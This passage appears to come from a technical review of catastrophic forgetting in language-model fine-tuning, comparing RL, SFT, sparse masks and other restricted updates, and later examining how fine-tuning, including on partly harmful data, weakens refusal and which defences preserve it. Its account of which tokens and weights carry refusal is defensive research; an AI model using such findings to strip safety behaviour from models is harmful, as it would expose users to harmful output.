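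Luo and colleagues criticize the usual KL penalty because it compares outputs on the new task, while forgetting happens on old ones. They prove that a small KL divergence per token on an old task limits how much the model's score on that task can change, although the limit loosens as answers get longer. A small KL divergence on the new task doesn't guarantee this. It can predict forgetting only if changes in outputs on the new task tend to accompany changes on old tasks. That seems more likely when the tasks are similar, which may be why the relationship between new-task KL and forgetting held within tasks but not across them in the 18 runs.

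The paper also attributes to Shenfeld and colleagues the view that GRPO's KL penalty protects old abilities, but they trained their language models without it. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that removing the penalty made little difference to GRPO on image recognition.

A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests that RL causes more forgetting when a model's behaviour has to change more to fit a new task. They represented the model's old knowledge and its behaviour on the new task as two bell curves, and moved the second curve towards a target. RL left the old curve nearly intact when the target was close, but began to damage it as the distance grew. Unfamiliar tasks like those chosen by Luo and colleagues may require a change that large.

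Theoretical comparisons of this kind can also favour RL through their choice of training targets. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), the RL target explicitly includes the old behaviour, while the SFT target includes it only if the developer mixes old examples into the data. If a share λ of the data is old, the best SFT solution gives the old behaviour a probability of λ. This difference in targets accounts for part of RL's advantage in the theory.

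RL's advantage can also be small when the new and old tasks resemble each other. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) trained Qwen models of six sizes to call software functions and tested them on datasets they hadn't been trained on. GRPO did best in 29 of 54 settings and SFT in 19, but GRPO's average lead over SFT was less than one point. These tests measure transfer to related tasks, which is easier than retaining unrelated abilities.

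Some studies can't compare RL and SFT from the same starting point. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) tests whether RL preserves a model's internal circuits better than SFT, but its RL model was trained from the SFT model. This design can show what RL adds to SFT, but not how well RL alone would have preserved the original model's circuits.

### Dense updates that forget little

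Dense updates don't always cause forgetting, so sparsity isn't necessary for retention. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights with LoRA, whose updates are usually dense. Standard LoRA training caused severe forgetting. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 almost eliminated it, but the models learned somewhat less. With a coefficient of 0.001 and text similar to the pretraining data, the models learned as much as with standard training and forgot less than a seventh as much. The training text was still off-policy and the updates were presumably still dense, so the most natural explanation for the reduced forgetting is that the models' outputs shifted less.

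The repair method of Abro and Tahir supports the same conclusion. It keeps only the strongest singular directions of an update, which usually leaves the update dense. It repaired 81% of the damage on average and kept 97% of the accuracy on the new task. A rival method, which makes the update sparse by resetting 90% of the individual weight changes, repaired 87% of the damage but kept only 78% of the accuracy on the new task.

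The choice of weights seems to matter more than their number. Luo and colleagues tested a penalty on moving the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. This raised the final average on their five tasks from 55.9% to 67.3%, with almost no loss in initial learning. Applying the penalty to the same number of random weights gave only 56.2%. For the most-moved weights, an L1 penalty worked best, while an L2 penalty gave 57.4%. But an L2 penalty with the same coefficient is far weaker for tiny changes, so the difference may reflect the strength of the penalty more than sparsity. The L1 penalty on the most-moved weights also reduced how much the model's outputs shifted on old tasks.

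The damage from a weight change also depends on the base model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a 1-billion-weight OLMo model pretrained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After the same instruction training, the version with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several standard tests. Random noise of a fixed size also did more damage to models with longer pretraining. They call this catastrophic overtraining and attribute it to weights becoming more sensitive to any change. Two updates with the same sparsity and norm can therefore cause different amounts of forgetting in different models, so a count of changed weights can't predict forgetting across models without a measure of their sensitivity.

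The experiments favour output shift as the more direct cause of forgetting, and fresh on-policy data as a dependable way to limit that shift. The support is weaker than the ParityMNIST result suggests, because KL on the new task is a poor guide to which SFT runs forget more and doesn't transfer well between tasks. The sparsity explanation has no comparable support. Most of its evidence is that RL updates are usually sparse and RL usually causes less forgetting, which the other explanations account for equally well.

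None of these experiments varied sparsity while holding the KL divergence fixed. Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison of BF16 and FP32 comes closest, but they don't report KL or forgetting separately for the two formats, and the extra changes that FP32 preserves are tiny. The comparison is good evidence that rounding small changes to zero doesn't protect a model, but it can't show whether concentrating larger changes in fewer weights would.

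## What happens when fine-tuning is restricted to a few weights on purpose?

Freezing most of the weights while keeping the data and loss the same tests the effect of sparsity more directly than comparing RL with SFT. If sparsity itself protects old abilities, training even a random subset of the weights should reduce forgetting. A random subset should help much less than a carefully selected one if the protection depends on which weights are trained.

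### Training through a mask

Most of these methods work the same way. Researchers give every weight a score, build a mask M that is 1 for the weights they want to train and 0 for the rest, and apply the mask at every gradient step:

θ ← θ − η · M ⊙ ∇L

Here η is the learning rate and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a weight with a mask value of 0 gets no gradient. If a fixed mask lets 20% of the weights train, the final update is at least 80% sparse in any number format. If the mask changes from batch to batch, each step is sparse but the final update may not be.

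Masking the gradient isn't always enough to freeze a weight. If the mask changes during training, Adam's momentum can keep moving a weight after the mask excludes it. Weight decay also shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, including those with masked gradients. Plain SGD without weight decay avoids both problems.

### Large gradients and random choices

The simplest rule is to train the weights with the largest gradients on the new data. Song and colleagues use the first batch to choose these weights and then train the same set throughout. When they trained 0.8 million of RoBERTa-Large's 355 million weights this way, the model averaged 88.6 on a set of language-understanding tests, the same as with LoRA and just below the 88.9 from full fine-tuning. Training randomly chosen weights instead gave scores about two points lower on the two tests where they tried it.

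This rule finds weights that are useful for the new task, but it does nothing to protect performance on old tasks, and Song and colleagues didn't measure forgetting. It may even be harmful, since large gradients tend to fall on weights to which the model's outputs are sensitive. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) supports this concern. In its experiments, which applied masks inside a LoRA adapter over a sequence of tasks, the gradient-based mask led to more forgetting than a random mask of the same size. However, neither mask makes the update to the full weight matrix very sparse, because changing one entry in the second of LoRA's thin matrices changes a whole row of the full matrix.

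Models can learn new tasks well even when the trainable weights are chosen at random. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) trained OPT models, an older family from Meta, on 1,000 examples from each of 11 language tasks. With only 0.001% of its weights trainable, the 13-billion-weight model averaged 75.2, compared with 75.8 for full fine-tuning and 75.9 for LoRA. Random masking needed a far higher learning rate, up to 0.1, which made the other methods diverge. Xu and Zhang didn't test whether the models kept their old abilities either.

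*Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) trained SmolLM2, a chat model with 1.7 billion weights, to recognise handwritten digits written out as text. A purpose-built sparse method reached 98.4% accuracy, and QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, reached 99.5%. But QLoRA cut the model's score on school maths from 19.9% to 14.2%, while the sparse method caused only modest losses. Random masking caused about as little forgetting as the purpose-built method, which therefore had no clear advantage.

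### Weights that matter little for old tasks

Another approach is to train only the weights that contribute little to what the model can already do. *LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the feed-forward layers. The method uses questions from MMLU to score each row of the matrix that produces a layer's output. It scales the row's contribution from zero to full strength in seven steps and averages the gradient of the model's output score across those steps. It then trains the lowest-scoring rows, the same number in every layer, and freezes everything else.

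Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to call software functions and measured forgetting on six other tests of trivia, maths, common sense, programming and instruction following. DoRA and PiSSA are variants of LoRA. PiSSA trains the principal directions of the weight matrices.

| Training | Trainable weights | Function-calling accuracy | Average relative loss on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 42 million | 58.3% | 16.1% |
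| DoRA | 43 million | 58.9% | 4.9% |
| PiSSA | 42 million | 54.0% | 48.9% |
| LoKI, 10% of rows | 188 million | 56.8% | 0.3% |
| LoKI, 30% of rows | 563 million | 58.9% | 0.9% |

(The paper gives 1.23% for the last row, but its individual test scores average to 0.93%. It seems to have swapped this figure with the one for 20% of rows.)

DoRA and the larger version of LoKI learned the new task equally well, but LoKI forgot much less. LoKI also trained 13 times as many weights, so a small number of trainable parameters doesn't explain why it forgot less. LoKI's update covers about 7% of the model's weights, while updates from LoRA-type methods such as DoRA are usually dense.

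In a second experiment, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights learned to rate how well a text answers a search query. LoKI slightly outperformed full fine-tuning on the new task. Its scores on the other tests dropped by an average of 0.5%, compared with 84% for full fine-tuning. Both averages are misleading. With LoKI, the trivia score fell from 24.4% to 20.1%, but a large gain on a common-sense test offset this in the average. The fully fine-tuned model scored 0% on two multiple-choice tests, far worse than guessing, which suggests it no longer answered in the expected format.

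Wang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the same number of rows in the Qwen model. The average loss was 8.9% with equal numbers of low-scoring rows in each layer, 30.5% with the lowest-scoring rows in the whole model, and 39.0% with the highest-scoring. Spreading the rows evenly across layers reduced the loss more than choosing unimportant rows over important ones. They didn't test random rows spread evenly across layers, which might have worked nearly as well as LoKI.

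The low-scoring rows also contribute to the model's performance. When Wang and colleagues set the lowest-scoring 1% of rows in the Llama model to zero, performance on the other tests fell by 11.4%, compared with 36.7% when they zeroed the highest-scoring 1%.

### Memory slots for new facts

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) use a model that is already divided into small parts. They replace one feed-forward layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory layer, a pool of a million slots that each hold a key and a value. For each token, the layer finds the slots whose keys best match the current activations and adds up their values, so each token uses only a tiny fraction of the pool.

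Some slots serve many kinds of text, so training every slot that a new fact uses could still damage old knowledge. Lin and colleagues therefore rank the slots with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words characteristic of a document:

score(i) = (uses of slot i / uses of all slots) × log( (N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1) )

The first factor covers the current training batch. N is the number of background batches of ordinary text, and nᵢ is how many of them use slot i. With 1,000 background batches, the logarithm is about 0.001 for a slot that 999 of them use, and 4.6 for a slot that nine of them use. If the current batch uses both slots equally often, the rarer one gets a score about 4,600 times as high. Training changes only the values in the top-ranked slots and leaves the rest of the model frozen.

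The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, from batches of paraphrases. For the same amount of learning, the score on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues tried a range of learning rates for each method, so a poorly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the difference. They used SGD for sparse memory fine-tuning and AdamW for the others, but sparse memory fine-tuning also caused less forgetting when all three used AdamW.

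The baselines didn't have a memory layer, so this comparison can't separate the effect of adding the layer from the effect of training only a few of its slots. Tests within the memory model are more informative. Training all the slots that a batch used led to more forgetting without much more learning. So did training the same number of slots as the original method but choosing them by use alone, without the comparison to background text. Since the number of slots was the same in this second test, the extra forgetting must come from which slots were trained.

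Each step is very sparse, but the steps may add up to a dense update over the whole run. Training 500 slots for each of 1,000 facts could change up to half of the pool. In a second experiment, the model learned from 1,824 passages and trained 10,000 slots for each, which adds up to about 18 times the size of the pool, counting repeats. The method's success therefore doesn't show that the final update has to be sparse.

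Lin and colleagues didn't compare their choice of slots with a random choice. A fair control would pick at random from the slots the batch uses, because the others get no gradient.

Most existing models have no memory layer, and adding one takes extra training. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three feed-forward layers in a small Qwen model with memory layers, which damaged the model until they retrained the new layers on general conversations. They also tried ranking slots by KL divergence, which favours slots that the batch uses unusually often compared with background text. The model retained more with TF-IDF on one dataset and with the KL ranking on another. Full fine-tuning caused more forgetting in both cases, but the model also learned less, so the settings for full fine-tuning may have been poor.

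### A random mask that preserved admissions of ignorance

In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model that has learned new facts still admits when it doesn't know something. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on invented contracts, invented authors or recent news. They then asked the models 187 questions about things that don't exist, such as the rules of an imaginary sport. People judged whether each response was a relevant admission of ignorance.

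SEAT freezes a random 80% of the weights and adds a KL penalty. For the penalty, Shen and colleagues copy each training question, replace the subject with an invented name, and penalise the model for answering differently from the base model. This discourages it from applying a new fact about one person or company to others. They tested the two parts separately with the Llama model and the contracts:

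| Training | Weights free to change | Appropriate admissions of ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0% |
| LoRA | Low-rank update | 0% |
| Full fine-tuning with KL penalty | 100% | 63.0% |
| Random mask | 20% | 80.6% |
| Mask that trains the largest weights | 20% | 85.8% |
| Mask that trains weights unimportant for abstention | 20% | 90.5% |
| Random mask with KL penalty (SEAT) | 20% | 95.4% |

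A random mask preserved most of the behaviour, which is the strongest evidence so far that imposed sparsity alone can protect behaviour. The importance-based mask appeared to do better, but that result is less convincing because Shen and colleagues chose its weights using the same questions they used for the test. With the KL penalty added, all three masks scored between 94% and 96%, so the choice of weights hardly mattered.

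Masking alone protected the model less well on questions that resembled the training data. One example in the paper is a question about the delivery address in a contract between two companies that weren't in the training set. The model trained with only a mask made up an address in Brussels, while the SEAT model replied that it had no such information. With SEAT, Llama also kept most of its other abilities. Its MMLU score barely changed, and its school maths score fell from 76.3% to 74.3%.

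More sparsity wasn't always better. The share of appropriate admissions peaked when 80% of the weights were frozen.

### Does a mask limit the change in activations?

Shen and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why masking should help. They first show that a model can't lose much of its tendency to abstain unless its final activations on unfamiliar questions change substantially. They then bound the change in a layer's activations R after one gradient step:

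‖R(θ′) − R(θ)‖ ≤ η · K · ‖M ⊙ ∇L‖ ≤ η · K · ‖∇L‖

K is the maximum rate at which the activations can change as the weights change. The second inequality holds because setting some entries of a gradient to zero can't make it longer. The bound for a masked step is therefore at least as tight as the bound for a full step.

The proof is correct for a single step at the same learning rate, but Shen and colleagues' masked runs used twice the learning rate of full fine-tuning for Llama and three times the rate for Qwen. A random 20% of a gradient's entries has about √0.2, or 45%, of the full gradient's length. At twice the learning rate, the masked step's bound is about 89% of the full step's, so masking has a small advantage for Llama. At three times the rate, it is about 134%, so the masked step has the looser bound for Qwen.

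The advantage also disappears if both methods have to make the same progress on the new task. Suppose a model has five weights, each with a gradient of 1. Moving all five by 0.1 against the gradient lowers the loss by about 0.5, with an update of length 0.22. If a mask allows only one weight to move, it has to move by 0.5 to achieve the same reduction, so the update has length 0.5. For small steps, following the full gradient gives the shortest update for a given reduction in loss. Real training takes many steps on a curved loss, but Xu and Zhang found the same pattern there. Their sparser masks needed larger learning rates or more steps, and the trained weights ended up further from their starting values.

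An upper bound also doesn't determine how much the activations change. For example, an old activation might equal the difference between two weights, both of which have a gradient of 1 on the new task. A full step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves both weights equally, so the activation stays the same. A masked step moves only one of them, so the activation changes by 0.1. The masked step therefore changes the activation more, even though its upper bound is lower (0.14 compared with 0.2).

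Shen and colleagues found that activations on unfamiliar questions drifted less as they froze more weights. But they list only one learning rate for each model's masked runs. If they used it for every mask, the sparser runs also took shorter steps, which could explain part of the trend.

These problems make the bound a poor explanation of the experimental result, but they don't weaken the result itself. The masked models kept much more of their ability to abstain despite the higher learning rates.

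### Reverting selected weights

Researchers can also apply a mask after training, by returning some weights to their earlier values. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen reasoning model with GRPO on code, maths, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The model's maths score rose to 66.5% after the maths stage, then fell to 59.9% after question answering and 57.7% after creative writing.

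The loss happened even though RL barely changed most of the weights. Ding and colleagues trained four separate models on one subject each, and 77% to 89% of the weights in these models changed by less than 10⁻⁷. Evidently, a model can forget even when the update is sparse.

To repair the damage from the question-answering stage, they looked for feed-forward neurons that were active in both subjects and whose weights had changed a lot during question-answering training, in a direction that opposed their earlier change during maths training. They then restored those neurons' weights to their values at the end of the maths stage, without further training.

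| Weights reverted | Maths score | Share of maths loss recovered | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 0% | 0 |
| Random, 1.3% | 59.5% | −6.3% | +0.01 |
| Selected neurons, 1.3% | 61.3% | 20.4% | −0.06 |
| Selected neurons and attention weights, 9.8% | 63.7% | 57.4% | −0.13 |
| All | 66.5% | 100% | −1.81 |

Reverting 9.8% of the weights recovered more than half of the lost maths ability and kept about 93% of the gain in question answering, so much of the conflict between the two subjects seems to lie in a limited set of weights. Briefly training the final model on maths again worked better still, raising its maths score from 57.7% to 66.0% with small changes in the other subjects.

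The random control is weaker than it looks because most weights had hardly changed, so reverting a random 1.3% undid much less of the training than reverting neurons chosen partly for their large changes. A better control would undo the same total amount of change. Still, a selection that ignored the size of the changes recovered 9.9% of the loss, so size probably isn't the whole explanation. As with LoKI, the distribution of neurons across layers mattered. Ranking neurons by activity alone worked as well as the full method only when it used the same number of neurons in each layer as the full method.

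Ding and colleagues also found that, at the end of the maths stage, the maths loss curved 4.5 times as sharply along the selected changes as along random changes matched by layer. This suggests that maths was unusually sensitive to the selected changes. But the measured curvature became negative at two later checkpoints, and they did each training run only once, so both the explanation and the exact recovery figures are uncertain.

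### Which comparisons are fair?

A fair test of imposed sparsity has to meet three conditions:

- The methods reach equal performance on the new task.
- Each method has its own tuned learning rate, because a rate that suits full fine-tuning can be far too low for a sparse mask.
- The comparison includes a random mask with the same number of trainable weights, preferably with the same number in each layer. Without it, nobody can tell whether the benefit comes from sparsity or from the choice of weights.

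The test also has to measure old abilities, which much of the work on efficient fine-tuning doesn't do.

| Study | Equal on new task | Learning rates tuned | Random mask | Old abilities tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues (SEAT) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues (LoKI) | Yes, against DoRA | Partly | No | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues (memory slots) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
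| Goyal and colleagues (memory slots) | No | Not reported | No | Yes |
| Xu and Zhang (random masks) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Wang and colleagues only partly controlled for learning rate, because they lowered LoKI's rate as they trained more rows. In the Qwen experiment, the rate for 30% of rows was 0.4 times the rate for 10%, which may be why the model forgot less when LoKI trained more weights. Some of their baselines were also finished models from the datasets' publishers, who had no reason to tune them for low forgetting.

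*From Parameters to Data* (2026) illustrates why the random control matters. It trains about a tenth of a model's attention heads, chosen for their role in the new task, and reports less forgetting than with LoRA or full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on the same examples cut the MMLU score from 74.2% to 56.3%. But these comparisons don't show how much of the benefit comes from selecting those heads and how much from freezing the rest of the model.

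Only SEAT meets all the conditions, but even there the equality is hard to interpret. Shen and colleagues measured learning on the training questions, and nearly every method scored close to 100%. Full fine-tuning might have reached that score early and then done most of its damage in the remaining steps. Stopping each run as soon as it reached 95% would rule this out. Measuring the KL divergence on unfamiliar questions at that point would also show whether the mask protects the model by limiting the shift in its outputs or in some other way.

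## Do restricted updates keep refusal and other safety behaviour intact?

Refusal of harmful requests is the safety behaviour researchers test most often, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken it. In several experiments, limits on well-chosen weights, directions or output tokens kept refusal nearly intact, but freezing a random 90% of the weights did not. Shen and colleagues found that a random mask did preserve most of a model's admissions of ignorance.

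### How harmless training can weaken refusal

Researchers first showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary data could make it comply with more harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured the effect in two chat models of that period, Llama 2 and Gemma 1.1, each with 7 billion weights. They trained the models on dialogue summaries, database queries or school maths, then gave them 330 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The figures are the percentage of requests that got harmful answers:

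| Training data | Llama 2, ordinary SFT | Llama 2, opening protected | Gemma, ordinary SFT | Gemma, opening protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | – | 1.8% | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Ordinary training seriously weakened refusal in Llama 2 on two of the three tasks but hardly affected it in Gemma, so training on harmless data doesn't always weaken refusal.

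Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that refusal is fragile because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. In their tests, Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they began the answers of the pretrained version, which had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model can therefore appear safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

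SFT pushes hardest on these early tokens, because its push on a target token equals one minus the probability the model gives that token. An opening word with a probability of 2% gets a push of 0.98, while a later word that the preceding text has made 80% likely gets only 0.2. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a model on harmful examples, the loss and gradient were largest at the first few positions, where the model's probabilities also moved furthest from those of the original model. They suggest that early tokens may also play an important role when the training data is harmless.

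This kind of concentration refers to positions in the text, not to the number of weights that change. The gradient from a single token can reach nearly every weight in the model, so a change in behaviour confined to the opening words can come from a dense update.

To test their explanation, they changed the SFT loss so that it protects the opening. The new loss multiplies the gradient for each target token by

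w = 2σ( β · log( π_start(token) / π(token) ) )

where π_start is the model before fine-tuning. At the start of training, w is 1 and the method is identical to SFT. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was, w falls to 0.02 if β is 2, the value they used for the second to fifth tokens. From the sixth token on, β is 0.1 and w is still 0.89, so the rest of the answer trains almost normally.

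The "opening protected" columns show that this method prevented most of the damage to Llama 2, but the model's maths score rose only from 25.5% to 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary SFT. On the other tasks, and on all three for Gemma, the method lowered scores by less than 2 points relative to ordinary SFT. It doesn't freeze any weights, so the result supports the view that limiting the shift in outputs is what protects old behaviour.

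### Adding safety to a capable model

Developers often teach a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned to reason, and this can damage its reasoning, an effect researchers call the "safety tax". Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, asked whether a low-rank update would avoid this effect. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights on harmful requests paired with short refusals. They updated all the weights in one version of each model and used rank-1 LoRA in the feed-forward layers of the other.

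They measured safety on 310 requests from StrongREJECT, a set of questions that a model should decline, with Meta's Llama Guard 3 as the judge. They measured reasoning on the 2024 AIME, a graduate-level science test and two programming tests. Full fine-tuning made the models safe but less accurate on the reasoning tests. For the model with 7 billion weights, the best LoRA checkpoints beat the original model on every reasoning test, and their safety score was about 0.03 lower than full fine-tuning's on a scale from 0 to 1. For the model with 14 billion weights, LoRA was about as safe as full fine-tuning and lost a little reasoning ability.

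The LoRA updates were low-rank but presumably dense within the matrices they changed. Reasoning can therefore survive changes to nearly every feed-forward weight, which is evidence against the idea that leaving weights unchanged protects it. Higher ranks generally reduced reasoning scores, and training only 16 middle layers worked almost as well as training all 48.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that LoRA interferes less than full fine-tuning with the directions that reasoning depends on. Full fine-tuning changed the weights along many directions, with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers of the larger model. LoRA's updates also overlapped less with the principal directions of the original weights, but the difference was sometimes small, and reducing the overlap further did not consistently improve results.

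The learning rate might be a simpler explanation. Both methods used 5 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the highest SFT rate reported for the released models compared earlier. A lower rate might have reduced the damage from full fine-tuning.

Part of the tax may come from refusals rather than lost reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully fine-tuned model often refused to answer programming questions unless the test supplied the start of an answer. A model gets no credit for a harmless question it refuses, even if it could have solved the problem. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers would show how much ability the training removed.

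The benefit of safety training by SFT also varies between models. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that the same safety data clearly improved R1-Distill-Qwen-7B but raised the safety score of a small IBM Granite model by only 0.02. Both models in the LoRA study come from the R1-Distill-Qwen family, so its results may not hold for other model families.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, tested a sparse update. They score each weight by estimating how much a change of typical size to it would alter a judge's rating of the model's answers to harmful requests. Their method for making a model safer, Safety Enhancement Tuning (SET), trains only the highest-scoring 1% of weights for 100 steps.

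They applied it to three pretrained models without explicit safety training and tested them on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a successful attack. These are the rates of attack success after training on examples of refusal:

| Model | Before | Random 1% | LoRA | SET | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
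| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.4% | 61.2% | 31.8% | 7.2% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 55.1% | 46.2% | 23.4% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 32.7% | 18.4% | 5.2% | 4.0% |

(For Llama, the paper's text gives 9.1% for SET and 35.0% for the random 1%.)

According to the abstract, SET cuts attack success by over 50%. This holds as a relative reduction for every combination of model, training data and test in the paper. The absolute reductions range from 33.8 to 65.2 percentage points.

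SET came within 1.6 points of full fine-tuning every time, which is strong evidence that a model can learn to refuse through a small share of its weights. The comparison with random weights is less convincing, because both masks used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and earlier experiments found that random subsets need much higher rates. With a tuned rate, the random 1% might have done considerably better.

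Qi, Wu and colleagues also report that SET left scores for school maths, general knowledge and programming nearly unchanged, while full fine-tuning lowered them. However, they label the models in this comparison as the chat versions, and the safety results come from the pretrained versions. Measuring abilities and safety in the same models would be more convincing.

### Adding a skill to a safe model

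The same scores can also be used for the opposite task, teaching a new skill without weakening refusal. In Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA), Qi, Wu and colleagues trained only the lowest-scoring 10% of weights and froze the rest. They trained chat versions of the same three models on news classification, medical questions or school maths for about 1,000 steps. They then tested the models on HarmBench and on WildJailbreak, which contains harmful requests disguised with jailbreak tactics.

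The table gives the rise in attack success, in percentage points, across all nine combinations of model and task:

| Weights trained | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 8.8 to 11.4 | 15.3 to 17.8 |
| Lowest-scoring 10% (SPA) | 0.1 to 1.1 | 1.7 to 2.0 |

The paper's claim that SPA keeps the degradation within 1% is therefore slightly overstated, especially for WildJailbreak. The comparison is still a good one, because both masks selected the same number of weights to train. SPA also scored 0.1 to 0.7 points higher on the new task every time, so it did not protect refusal by learning less.

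The random-mask result in the SPA comparison is evidence against the idea that sparsity itself protects safety. The mask froze 90% of the weights and the training data was harmless, yet the models became clearly easier to attack. This doesn't contradict Shen and colleagues' result with a random mask, because the SPA comparison has no full fine-tuning run, which might have weakened refusal even more.

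It is also unclear how much damage this training normally does. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), ordinary LoRA training of the same 7-billion-weight Qwen chat model on the same news dataset raised attack success on HarmBench only from 7% to 8%. In the SPA study, training with the random mask raised it from 32.0% to 42.3%.

The studies used different training methods, but their attack success rates differ even for the model before training, at 7% and 32%. Wang, Shi and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as the judge, and Qi, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o. Differences in prompts or generation settings may also have contributed. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the model and the benchmark have the same names.

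### Limits on tokens and directions

Wang, Shi and colleagues designed PACT to protect a small set of output tokens. These are tokens that a chat model gives more probability than its pretrained version does when answering harmful requests. The top ones include "I", "cannot" and "but". During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL penalty that keeps the probabilities of 50 such tokens close to their values in the original chat model. It can be used with any training method, and they used it with LoRA.

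In most of their tests, 10% of the training examples are harmful, which makes safety harder to preserve than when all the data is harmless. The following results are for the Qwen model trained on news classification. Each row from "50 safety tokens" onwards adds one element to the row above.

| Training | News accuracy | Attack success, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 7.0% |
| LoRA without a penalty | 89.9% | 95.0% |
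| KL penalty on all tokens | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| KL penalty on 50 safety tokens | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| Stronger penalty on the most important tokens | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| Reference model partly ignores the prompt | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| That adjustment fades later in the answer | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Using 50 tokens instead of the whole vocabulary lowered attack success by only 4 points on this test. The biggest improvement came from changing the reference, meaning the predictions that the fine-tuned model is kept close to. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the original chat model predicts each next token from the prompt and the answer so far. Once part of the harmful answer is there, the model may no longer be likely to refuse, so staying close to its predictions protects very little. Wang, Shi and colleagues therefore mixed in the same model's predictions without the prompt, which preserved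 refusal much better.

When 10% of the training data was harmful, PACT lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by 0.8 to 3.1 points across the three tasks. Protection was less complete on maths, where attack success was still 29.5%. With entirely harmless news data, PACT reduced attack success from 8% to 6% but cut accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%, a fairly large loss given how little damage ordinary training had caused.

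Another approach restricts the direction of the update. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, subtract the weights of a pretrained model from those of its chat version to get an alignment direction, d. They then add a penalty to the loss:

loss = task loss + λ · ‖ΔW − (part of ΔW along d)‖²

Movement along d is free, and movement in any other direction adds to the penalty. They averaged results for the Llama 2 chat model over four tasks, again with 10% harmful data. The share of harmful answers fell from 35.5% with ordinary LoRA training to 6.9%, and average task performance rose from 63.1% to 65.6%. (The smaller gains in the abstract match a comparison with Safe LoRA, an earlier defence.)

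Yang and colleagues also found that they could move the weights 13 to 67 times as far along d as along the direction of a harmful update before safety broke down. Density alone doesn't distinguish these two directions, so this suggests that the direction of an update matters a great deal.

Their other evidence is weaker. They found that harmful updates are almost at right angles to d, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, and concluded that d contains important safety information. But both angles are within half a degree of 90, which is normal for unrelated directions in such a large space. If harmful training simply reversed the alignment update, the cosine would be clearly negative.

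The penalty may also work simply because it keeps the model close to its starting weights, not because of anything particular to d. If d is a single direction in a matrix of 16.8 million entries, almost all of any ordinary update lies outside it, so penalising everything outside d is nearly the same as penalising distance from the starting model. This would also explain why penalising movement along d instead did not reduce harmful answers, since that penalty restricts almost nothing. An ordinary L2 penalty, tuned to give the same task performance, would be the natural control.

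AsFT did not work reliably when Wang, Shi and colleagues tested it on maths data with 10% harmful examples. Attack success on HarmBench was 7% for a Llama model with 1 billion weights, but 95% for one with 8 billion and 87% for a Gemma model with 9 billion. Ordinary training gave 87% and 86% for the two larger models, so AsFT did not protect them. Wang, Shi and colleagues developed a competing method and may not have tuned AsFT as carefully as their own, but their results show that AsFT's published settings don't transfer automatically.

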